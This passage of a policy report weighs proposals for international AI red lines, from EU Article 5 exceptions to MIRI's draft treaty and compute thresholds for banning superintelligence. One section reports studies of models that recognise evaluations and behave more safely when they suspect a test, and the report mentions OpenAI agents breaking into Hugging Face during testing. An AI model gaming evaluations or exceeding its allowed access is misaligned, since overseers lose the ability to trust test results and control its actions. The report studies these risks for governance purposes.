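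The weapons line is more awkward because it could treat open and closed developers differently. Suppose two developers build equally capable models, but only the one that keeps its weights private can add working safeguards. A rule against deploying models that help with weapons would let that developer sell its model and forbid the other to publish. LeCun could fairly say that this favours the closed companies, and the rule's defenders could fairly reply that the open model would be riskier. So far governments have mostly avoided choosing between restricting open-weight models and accepting that risk. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them yet, and the Trump administration has encouraged developers to publish them.

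Filtering training data might let open models meet a red line on weapons. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data, so their models never learned the material. The models stayed ignorant through as much as 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, and the filtering did not reduce their ability on unrelated subjects. The models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in a prompt. Filtering works for pathogens because most users never need to know about them. It would be much harder for hacking, because a model learns most of that from the same code that makes it a good programmer.

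## Do red lines about future catastrophes neglect people harmed now?

Some critics of the red-lines campaign would ban many uses of AI but object to the campaign's priorities. They object that campaigners warn of machines escaping human control while police forces, employers and welfare offices already use AI on people who cannot refuse it. Most of these critics work for human rights organisations or research institutes that study AI's social effects. They claim that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms, that it flatters the companies that cause those harms, and that governments exempt their own police and armies from the bans they adopt. The claim about exemptions has much stronger evidence than the other two.

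### What the critics want

Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, after losing her job at Google. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, she and three colleagues replied that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with automated systems, and that it was dangerous to be distracted by a fantasised utopia or apocalypse. According to UC Davis School of Law's *CILS Presents Dr. Timnit Gebru, DAIR Founder and Executive Director*, she has since blamed the quest for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) for labour exploitation and centralised power, and linked the movement behind it to twentieth-century eugenics.

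In *Frugal AI*, an interview that the AI Now Institute published before the Delhi summit, Gebru (2026) argues against building one giant model for everything, though she does not discuss red lines. Her example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech and sometimes invents text. In one case it turned a remark about a necklace into a statement that a man had held a "terror knife" and killed people. She adds that doctors use Whisper for notes on patients, and that without the original recording nobody can check what the patient said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of the transcripts tested contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken, and that 38% of those inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence.

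None of the Global Call's ten examples would cover this, and a ban would do little for the small companies Gebru works with, which build tools for languages such as those of Ethiopia and Ghana. When Meta announced a model that translates 200 languages, potential investors told some of these companies to close. Gebru wants such groups to share data and computing power, and engineers to go back to building tools for particular tasks. She argues that a general chatbot will never be safe because nobody has defined what should go in or come out. Stuart Russell similarly said that no large language model could be shown to obey even four simple rules.

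In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. This line resembles the Global Call's example on impersonation, but the paper asked researchers to understand and model the effects of such work to block foreseeable harm, which is closer to a duty of care than to a prohibition.

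Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain the diversion claim more fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, from the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because the product outweighs any harm to people alive today, such as a wrongly refused welfare payment. They also think this method favours short, easily modelled routes to disaster. In their example of a longer route, rights violations weaken democracy, a weak democracy fails to cooperate with others, and that failure leaves everyone exposed to a catastrophe. They consider this chain about as plausible as a takeover by misaligned AI, and complain that it gets far less attention.

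Human rights organisations have mostly taken up the phrase "red lines" for their own purposes. In January 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a digital rights network, joined about sixty other organisations in asking the European Commission for red lines in its coming AI law, including bans on predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance (identifying people en masse by their faces or other bodily features). Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) asks for much the same list at the international level. It reserves red lines for harms inherent in a system's purpose, where no safeguard would be enough. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Lampell's *Human Rights and AI Governance* (2026) asked for prohibitions or moratoria on uses that no government could make compatible with human rights. Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026), delivered at the same meeting, called for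 a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights and humanitarian law, but did not mention red lines.

The day after that statement, rights coalitions and the UN human rights office held a session on red lines. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants wanted to derive the lines from international human rights law and the knowledge of affected communities, and urged policymakers to rely on harms already documented instead of waiting for scientific consensus. The objection that red lines come too early does not apply to lines based on documented harms.

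### An experiment on the diversion claim

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi trace the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In June 2023, the journal's editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, objects that such critics want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. Neither side had much evidence about how talk of catastrophe affects the people who hear it.

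Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were split into four groups: one read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat; another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation; another read about benefits; and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

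The headlines about existential risk raised worry about it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested, and it is in the opposite direction to a distraction effect. The −0.42, from the second study, is the only result that favours the critics, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The third study did not reproduce it. The third study's estimate and unadjusted *p*-value (0.45) imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large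 as the second study's but not a small one. The format may explain part of the gap, since participants in the second study each rated one randomly chosen present harm and those in the third rated all of them.

Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones. This is a fairly good answer to the claim that doomsday stories make the public forget about bias and job losses. The LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats it as a complete answer and calls the claim "simply" untrue. Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

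Her caution is sensible because participants can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, while a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their published test uses the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak proxy for years of news coverage, and the participants were volunteers on a survey site, not ministers or foundation staff.

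### Legislative time and money

The evidence from real agendas is mixed. The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, concentrated on frontier models. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, protested that it left out the people most affected by AI. A two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, so the complaint was probably right on that occasion. But organisers then renamed the series, from a safety summit to an "action" summit in Paris and an "impact" summit in Delhi, and widened the programme so much that people worried about catastrophe soon began to complain.

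Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely linked to effective altruism, paid for a fellow in the office of US senator Martin Heinrich. He later became one of four senators who led a series of forums on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The influence is real, but it does not seem to have dominated the agenda. One of the nine forums dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

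California is a better test because its legislature has passed laws. In September 2025 the governor signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which concerns catastrophic risk. Two weeks later he signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and vetoed a stricter bill on chatbots for children because he thought it too broad. The law on catastrophic risk evidently did not keep the state from regulating present harms, though the example of one wealthy state with a large legislative staff does not show that the same would be true of a UN negotiation.

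The claim about money is harder to judge. Loi and his co-authors say that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is a large sum for this field, but whether it was diverted from work on present harms depends on where it would otherwise have gone. The foundation's other big causes include malaria and the welfare of farm animals, so the money would probably not have gone to campaigns against biased welfare software. Safety research more plausibly diverts researchers' time, since a graduate student who studies whether models scheme against their developers has less time to study how models treat asylum seekers.

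Some campaigners who worry about catastrophe now think they should talk more about present harms because doing so would help their own cause. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents, and concern rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. One member of the team works for the Centre for Future Generations, which signed the Global Call.

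### Whether catastrophe talk flatters the companies

Loi and colleagues also think that a focus on catastrophe suits AI companies. The companies keep profiting if AI stays under control, and lost profits won't matter if it doesn't, because nobody will be left to care about them. A company can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible without paying for the harms its products cause now. Warning that its product might end the world also implies that the product is very capable.

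This argument is persuasive about talk of catastrophe but much less so about bans. A binding red line on self-improving AI would restrict the work that the leading developers most want to do. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also held back products. AlgorithmWatch adds that the catastrophist outlook fits the politics of the current American administration. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's dismissal of existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

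The companies' record on present harms is also uneven. Anthropic lost Pentagon business over its limits on domestic surveillance, which is a present harm, so companies do not accept limits only on future dangers. But they have accepted few limits on either present or future harms that they could not later revise.

### The exceptions in Article 5

The EU's AI Act is the best test of the claim that governments exempt themselves, because its prohibitions are binding and cover many of the practices that rights groups campaigned against. Article 5, as adopted in 2024, prohibits eight practices, and these prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

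| Prohibited practice | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or subliminal techniques | Cases without significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Social scoring | Scores that lead to justified, proportionate treatment in a related context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Predictions not based solely on profiling or personality traits |
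| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Nothing specific |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Medical and safety uses; police and border checks |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired data; some police uses |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three purposes, described below |

Police may use live face recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in 16 kinds of crime, such as murder and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency police may start without approval, but they must request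 it without undue delay and within 24 hours at the latest. National law must allow the use, so a country can keep a complete ban.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live identification in public places outright, but member states insisted on these exceptions for the police. Retrospective identification, in which police run recorded footage through the same software, is not prohibited but counts as high-risk, which brings graded duties.

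The widest gap is in Article 2, which exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the whole Act, including its prohibitions, whether the user is a state agency or a private contractor. The penalties are also uneven. A company that breaks the prohibitions in Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Amnesty International complained in 2024 that the Act also lets European companies export systems that are banned in the EU.

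Hungary tested the prohibitions within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended them. Going to a banned march is a petty offence, far below the four-year threshold, so none of the three exceptions could apply. The legal argument was therefore about whether the system counted as live. Rights groups said it could match faces fast enough to qualify, while a system that compares photographs afterwards would fall outside the prohibition. The march went ahead that June with a very large crowd, and police later said they would not pursue those who had taken part.

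Even so, a shop that scores its customers' behaviour or an employer that reads its staff's emotions by camera now risks serious fines under Article 5, and police need permission for live searches that some forces had previously carried out under looser rules. Governments would probably not have accepted the Act without the exceptions. But critics predicted that a state would bind companies tightly, its police loosely and its army not at all, and that fairly describes the result. The Council of Europe's AI convention also leaves out national defence and does not require its parties to apply it to national security.

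The pattern of exempting defence is awkward for the campaign because two of its example red lines, on nuclear command and autonomous weapons, apply almost exclusively to militaries and would have almost no effect with such an exemption.

### UNESCO's recommendation in practice

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, have already adopted its example red line on mass surveillance. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which they adopted in November 2021, does state that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China and Russia both agreed to it. Lampell cites it and a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution to argue that red lines are not a radical proposition.

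Governments have not behaved as if they accepted a prohibition. In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women without headscarves. Reuters reported the same year that face recognition on the Moscow metro was helping police detain critics of the government before they had done anything. Democracies have expanded their systems too. According to the *Guardian*, police in England and Wales scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023.

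British police would deny that their use of facial recognition is mass surveillance, because they look for people on a watch list and delete the other faces at once. The recommendation defines neither "mass surveillance" nor "social scoring", so every government can say that it complies. For example, Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) argued that algorithms flagging Danish benefit claimants for fraud checks might amount to social scoring, but the Danish authority rejected the label.

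UNESCO cannot inspect or punish anyone and relies on governments to report on themselves every few years. The United States was not a member in 2021, so it did not have even an informal obligation. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026, which is also the Global Call's deadline.

The recommendation could still have some effect that is hard to see, for instance if officials in a country without such systems cited it as a reason not to buy them. But the campaign presents it as a red line that already exists. Five years of practice suggest that states agreed so readily because the sentence did not require them to stop anything.

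### One list for both kinds of harm

The campaign replies that its list covers both present and future harms. Half of its ten examples, those on surveillance, impersonation, children, persuasion and autonomous weapons, concern things that people already do with AI or soon could. The Call's signatories include Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Kate Crawford, whose 2016 article was an early version of the complaint that future risks divert attention from present harms; the director general of Reporters Without Borders; and Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group.

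Robinson and Crawford went further in March 2026, when they joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in signing *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former leaders. It covers biological and nuclear risks alongside mass surveillance and data centres' water use, and calls for a definition of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects. The sociologist Alondra Nelson and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who have both spent years studying AI's present harms, also signed. People from the two camps can evidently work together, although the declaration does not name anything that governments should ban.

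Amnesty International, Access Now, EDRi, AI Now and DAIR, the organisations that press the human rights critique hardest, are not among the groups that the campaign lists as signatories. There are many possible reasons for not signing an open letter, so their absence is weak evidence of their views on the campaign.

The critics have a better argument in the results of the campaign's workshops. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that "the same six risk domains" came up independently at every one. The domains range from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety but do not include surveillance, even though one workshop took place at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris.

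The Future Society's account of the London workshop lists human rights and justice as a separate domain. Participants discussed a ban on using AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression, including through cameras installed for another purpose. They also discussed barring AI from deciding criminal sentences, and giving people a real way to challenge any AI decision that materially affects their lives.

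The six domains are the subjects that came up at all six workshops. If a subject has an 80% chance of coming up at each workshop, independently of the others, the chance that it comes up at all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. For a subject with a 95% chance each time, it is about 74%. A subject could therefore be left out even if the organisers had nothing against it. The result also depends heavily on who was invited. Participants at a workshop attached to a conference of AI researchers, as the one in Singapore was, will probably talk more about hacking than about welfare.

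The omission would matter in a negotiation because diplomats usually begin with what everyone already accepts. Governments that watch their citizens closely would gladly leave surveillance off the list and later claim that this implied permission. The London participants expected this kind of trouble, noting that red lines based on human rights have limited reach in a world that includes non-democratic states, and that even democracies may add loopholes when they turn an agreement into national law.

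### The complaint that the two do not mix

Others complain that campaigners' lists include too many present harms. Oliver Habryka's objection that the lines were not very red applied partly to surveillance and impersonation, which are already so common that a ban would have to start by dismantling existing systems. Listing a nuclear launch alongside an undisclosed chatbot also suggests that the two are similarly serious, which makes it harder to persuade a government to treat every item as absolute.

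The World Economic Forum list by Russell and his colleagues shows the difficulty of including present harms among red lines. It puts inappropriate bias or discrimination, "whether intentional or inadvertent", alongside weapons of mass destruction. No developer could guarantee that a system that makes decisions about people will never be biased by accident. If every hiring tool crosses the line from the day it goes on sale, regulators will have to tolerate most breaches, and companies will learn that crossing a red line is normal.

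Rights groups reply that their red lines come from law that already binds states. Global Partners Digital argues that red lines apply the existing rule that governments may restrict rights such as privacy only when this is lawful, necessary and proportionate. This makes the lines less novel, but a proportionality test weighs harm against benefit, which a red line is supposed to rule out. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because the safeguards were too weak, but it also held that a state may run such a system if the safeguards are good enough. A ban on mass surveillance under any circumstances would therefore go further than that ruling.

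Some red lines on present harms are easy to draw. No purpose can justify sexual images of children, and punishing a person for a score calculated from unrelated behaviour is very hard to justify. Other harms build up gradually. Participants in the Geneva session on red lines argued that a use can become inherently objectionable through its scale, and gave mass surveillance and very large data centres as examples. They may well be right about the harm, but no single camera or data centre crosses a line, so somebody would have to decide how many to allow.

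## Are red lines too weak, and should superintelligence be banned outright?

Superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far more capable than humans, could develop gradually, as mass surveillance does, through many small steps that cross no red line. Some people who fear superintelligence think the Global Call's red lines on behaviour would stop a developer too late, if at all. They want governments to ban building it or cap the computing power used to train a model.

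### Why a behaviour line may come too late

Testers can find out whether a model can copy itself or help with a weapon only after it has been built. If the model recognises the test, it may behave better than in real use, and the testers may wrongly pass it. If they find a breach, the developer already has a dangerous system on its computers. Thieves could steal it, or it could do damage during the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff were already working with Astra when the company said it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model.

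In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that governments have to step in before anyone trains a superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about twenty years. They argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models, which requires much more intrusive rules.

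Supporters of behaviour lines can answer that developers save copies of a model during training and can test each one before the model is finished. A yellow line then gives some warning if abilities grow steadily. Scher and colleagues doubt that abilities will always grow steadily. They cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

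### Models that recognise a test

There is now good evidence that models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

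Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognize a test when asked, which is different from how often they suspect one unprompted. *SayDo* (2026) studied models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of episodes where the model kept steering the robot. One open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If it suspected a test half the time, testers would record an unsafe rate of about 31%, which would underestimate the danger if it never suspected a test in real use.

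The gap does not prove that suspicion made the model careful, because a blatantly dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. Suspicion also doesn't always help. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be right, but guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, it took more covert actions, and when they added such reasoning, it took fewer. But in other experiments, the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models, according to the review of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*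 (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

A good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and it will probably get weaker as models improve. This is a serious problem for the Global Call's red lines on AI behaviour but barely affects its red lines on AI use, because an inspector can check whether a general has given launch authority to a machine without relying on how the machine behaves in tests. Counting chips doesn't rely on test behaviour either, which is one reason advocates of a ban want to regulate hardware.

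### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). One count on the statement's website is 71,390 signatures, while PauseAI gives more than 110,000.

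The statement is both broader and softer than a red line in the Global Call's sense. It would prohibit a whole direction of research, but only until its two conditions are met. Stuart Russell, who signed it, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz titled his post about it *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

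The statement does not specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met. A government could measure public buy-in with a referendum or a poll. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, because researchers disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and somebody would have to choose whose opinion counts. The UN's new scientific panel might be able to judge this, but nobody has given it that job.

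The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said this meant that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95% must include people who had no opinion and people who would welcome superintelligence under some rules. The 64% majority is the better figure to cite.

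### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues drafted a possible treaty for such a prohibition. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report of code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only methods on an approved list |
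| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning chips with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared sites open to inspection |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Forbidden, with exceptions for narrow uses |
| Running existing models | Allowed, under monitoring at the large sites |

The treaty's upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the threshold. The treaty would therefore ban training new models with as much compute as some already in use when Scher's team wrote it. Other rules have set higher thresholds with lighter consequences. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, and an order by President Biden, which Trump has since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶, according to *Inference Scaling and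 AI Governance Technical Report*.

The drafters chose the limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to match the thresholds. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and they assume that a training run uses half of that capacity. Sixteen of them therefore reach the lower threshold in

10²² ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. The upper threshold would take them two years. Almost no private individual owns that many chips, so hobbyists could carry on as before.

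States would have 120 days to gather every larger cluster into declared sites. Scher's team thinks that a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the upper threshold in about 12 days, and one of 100 chips in about four months. The treaty would therefore have to rely on sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. A model just over the limit would not be a superintelligence, so a violator seeking one would have to stay hidden for much longer or find much better algorithms.

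A similar problem arose with a nuclear treaty that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The limit was a specific number, but each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic readings. For years American officials accused the Soviets of probable violations, while some seismologists said the formula used to convert the readings made the tests look too large. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better measurements.

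Governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and once strong controls on misuse were in place. Scher's team thinks this might take decades. They reject the idea that a short pause would be enough if AI did the safety research itself. They think early systems would be too weak to solve the problem and more capable ones might be too dangerous to trust with it.

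### A ban in the US Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence under American law. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of AI had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would generally bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP during the pause. A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison. A company could be dissolved by a court, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

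Some employees of the leading companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In late November one of its original backers, Representative Yassamin Ansari, called again for a pause and a ban in response to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves. VOA quotes Ansari as saying that action could not wait until 2027. The bill probably won't pass before then, since both versions were still in committee and unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

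### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, and they count operations only because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. A developer can calculate the number of operations in advance, and an inspector can check it against the chips. More computing has usually produced more capable models. The chips are also specialised and expensive, and only a few companies can make them.

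Better algorithms weaken the link between computing and danger, because each year developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations today will take

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. The usual estimate of *g* is 3, from data up to 2023. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve in about 4.2 years what 10²⁶ achieve now. A later estimate, in MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), puts the recent rate between 16 and 60, and its author expects about 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. At 20, the same change would take a year and a half.

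The higher estimate probably exaggerates the problem for a treaty. It compares models by their benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the benchmarks, and some of the gains come from teaching small models with the outputs of larger ones. Both kinds of gain would slow if nobody could train larger models. But even the lower rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years, so most proposals include regular revisions. The draft treaty in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which treats computing thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be risky.

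MIRI's draft goes further and bans research that improves algorithms. MIRI admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but fears that better algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. This is the least attractive part of the plan, because research is harder to police than chips. An idea about how to train a model can fit in an email, and inspectors would have to judge whether a mathematician's work on optimisation was heading in a forbidden direction.

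Computing can also improve a model after training, by letting it reason for longer on each problem or by running many copies together. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that a shift towards this kind of computing could undermine rules based on training. The draft treaty does not cap it, and its restrictions on methods leave out prompting. This gap was reasonable in 2025, when models seemed fairly safe to run. By the end of 2026 Astra existed, and a treaty on MIRI's terms would stop OpenAI from building a stronger model while leaving Astra available to anyone who could run it. The argument from late detection therefore also applies to a training ban that governments adopt after somebody has trained a dangerous model.

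### Whether superintelligence is any clearer than a red line

Oliver Habryka complained that the Global Call's lines were not very red. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied that superintelligence is also a blurry idea, and that there was a substantial chance developers would reach it gradually, with no obvious moment at which to stop. Existing definitions of superintelligence support his view.

| Source | What counts as superintelligence |
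|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| The statement's press release | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| MIRI's draft treaty | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to, or could disempower humanity |

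A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale match human performance across a broad range of tasks. But under MIRI's definition, nobody could be certain that a system qualified until it had killed everyone.

MIRI's treaty avoids this problem by relying very little on the definition of superintelligence. It treats any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This makes the ban precise but arbitrary, much like a speed limit. Segerie had also recommended to Habryka a conventional threshold that a technical body would revise, so on this point the two proposals differ mainly in what they measure and how early.

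### Whether a ban would make matters worse

Some people object that a ban would drive the work into secrecy, because the companies that now publish safety tests would stop the work and leave it to military laboratories that publish nothing. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to choose between letting a hidden project build superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

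A ban could raise the risk of catastrophe if a secret project were likely enough to succeed. Suppose an open race would certainly produce superintelligence, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, a figure Scher's team says many experts accept. Suppose also that superintelligence built in secret would be three times as dangerous. The ban would then lower the overall risk as long as the secret project had less than a one in three chance of succeeding. People who think that governments could hide clusters of 1,000 chips, and that algorithms will keep improving, will put that chance higher than people who think such a project would need a visible data centre.

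The lost benefits are harder to dismiss. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of humanity. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived. If we count only people alive today, a year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. A halt that removed a 10% risk would break even after about 13 years, much less than the decades MIRI has in mind. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the halt could last about 130 years before breaking even. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a long halt more readily, though AlgorithmWatch's objection to such calculations would apply here too.

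MIRI replies that most of the benefits do not require superintelligence. The treaty would let people keep using existing models and would allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. The Statement on Superintelligence also comes from people who want what Anthony Aguirre calls powerful tools for science and medicine. This reply is persuasive for AI systems that read scans, but much less so for undiscovered cures, because finding them might take a general system that is better than any human scientist.

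A ban would also concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, the governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto any decision. Governments would track chips and monitor researchers. The drafters acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse this. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence (one that does what its owners want), which would be worse. The reply has some merit, but it is unlikely to reassure the countries that have already complained at the Security Council about technological monopolies.

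A ban also looks less attainable than a list of red lines. Scher and colleagues state that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The Global Call's organisers chose red lines for that reason, and they left the word "extinction" out of their text because they believed it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing.

### What the slowdowns of 2026 showed

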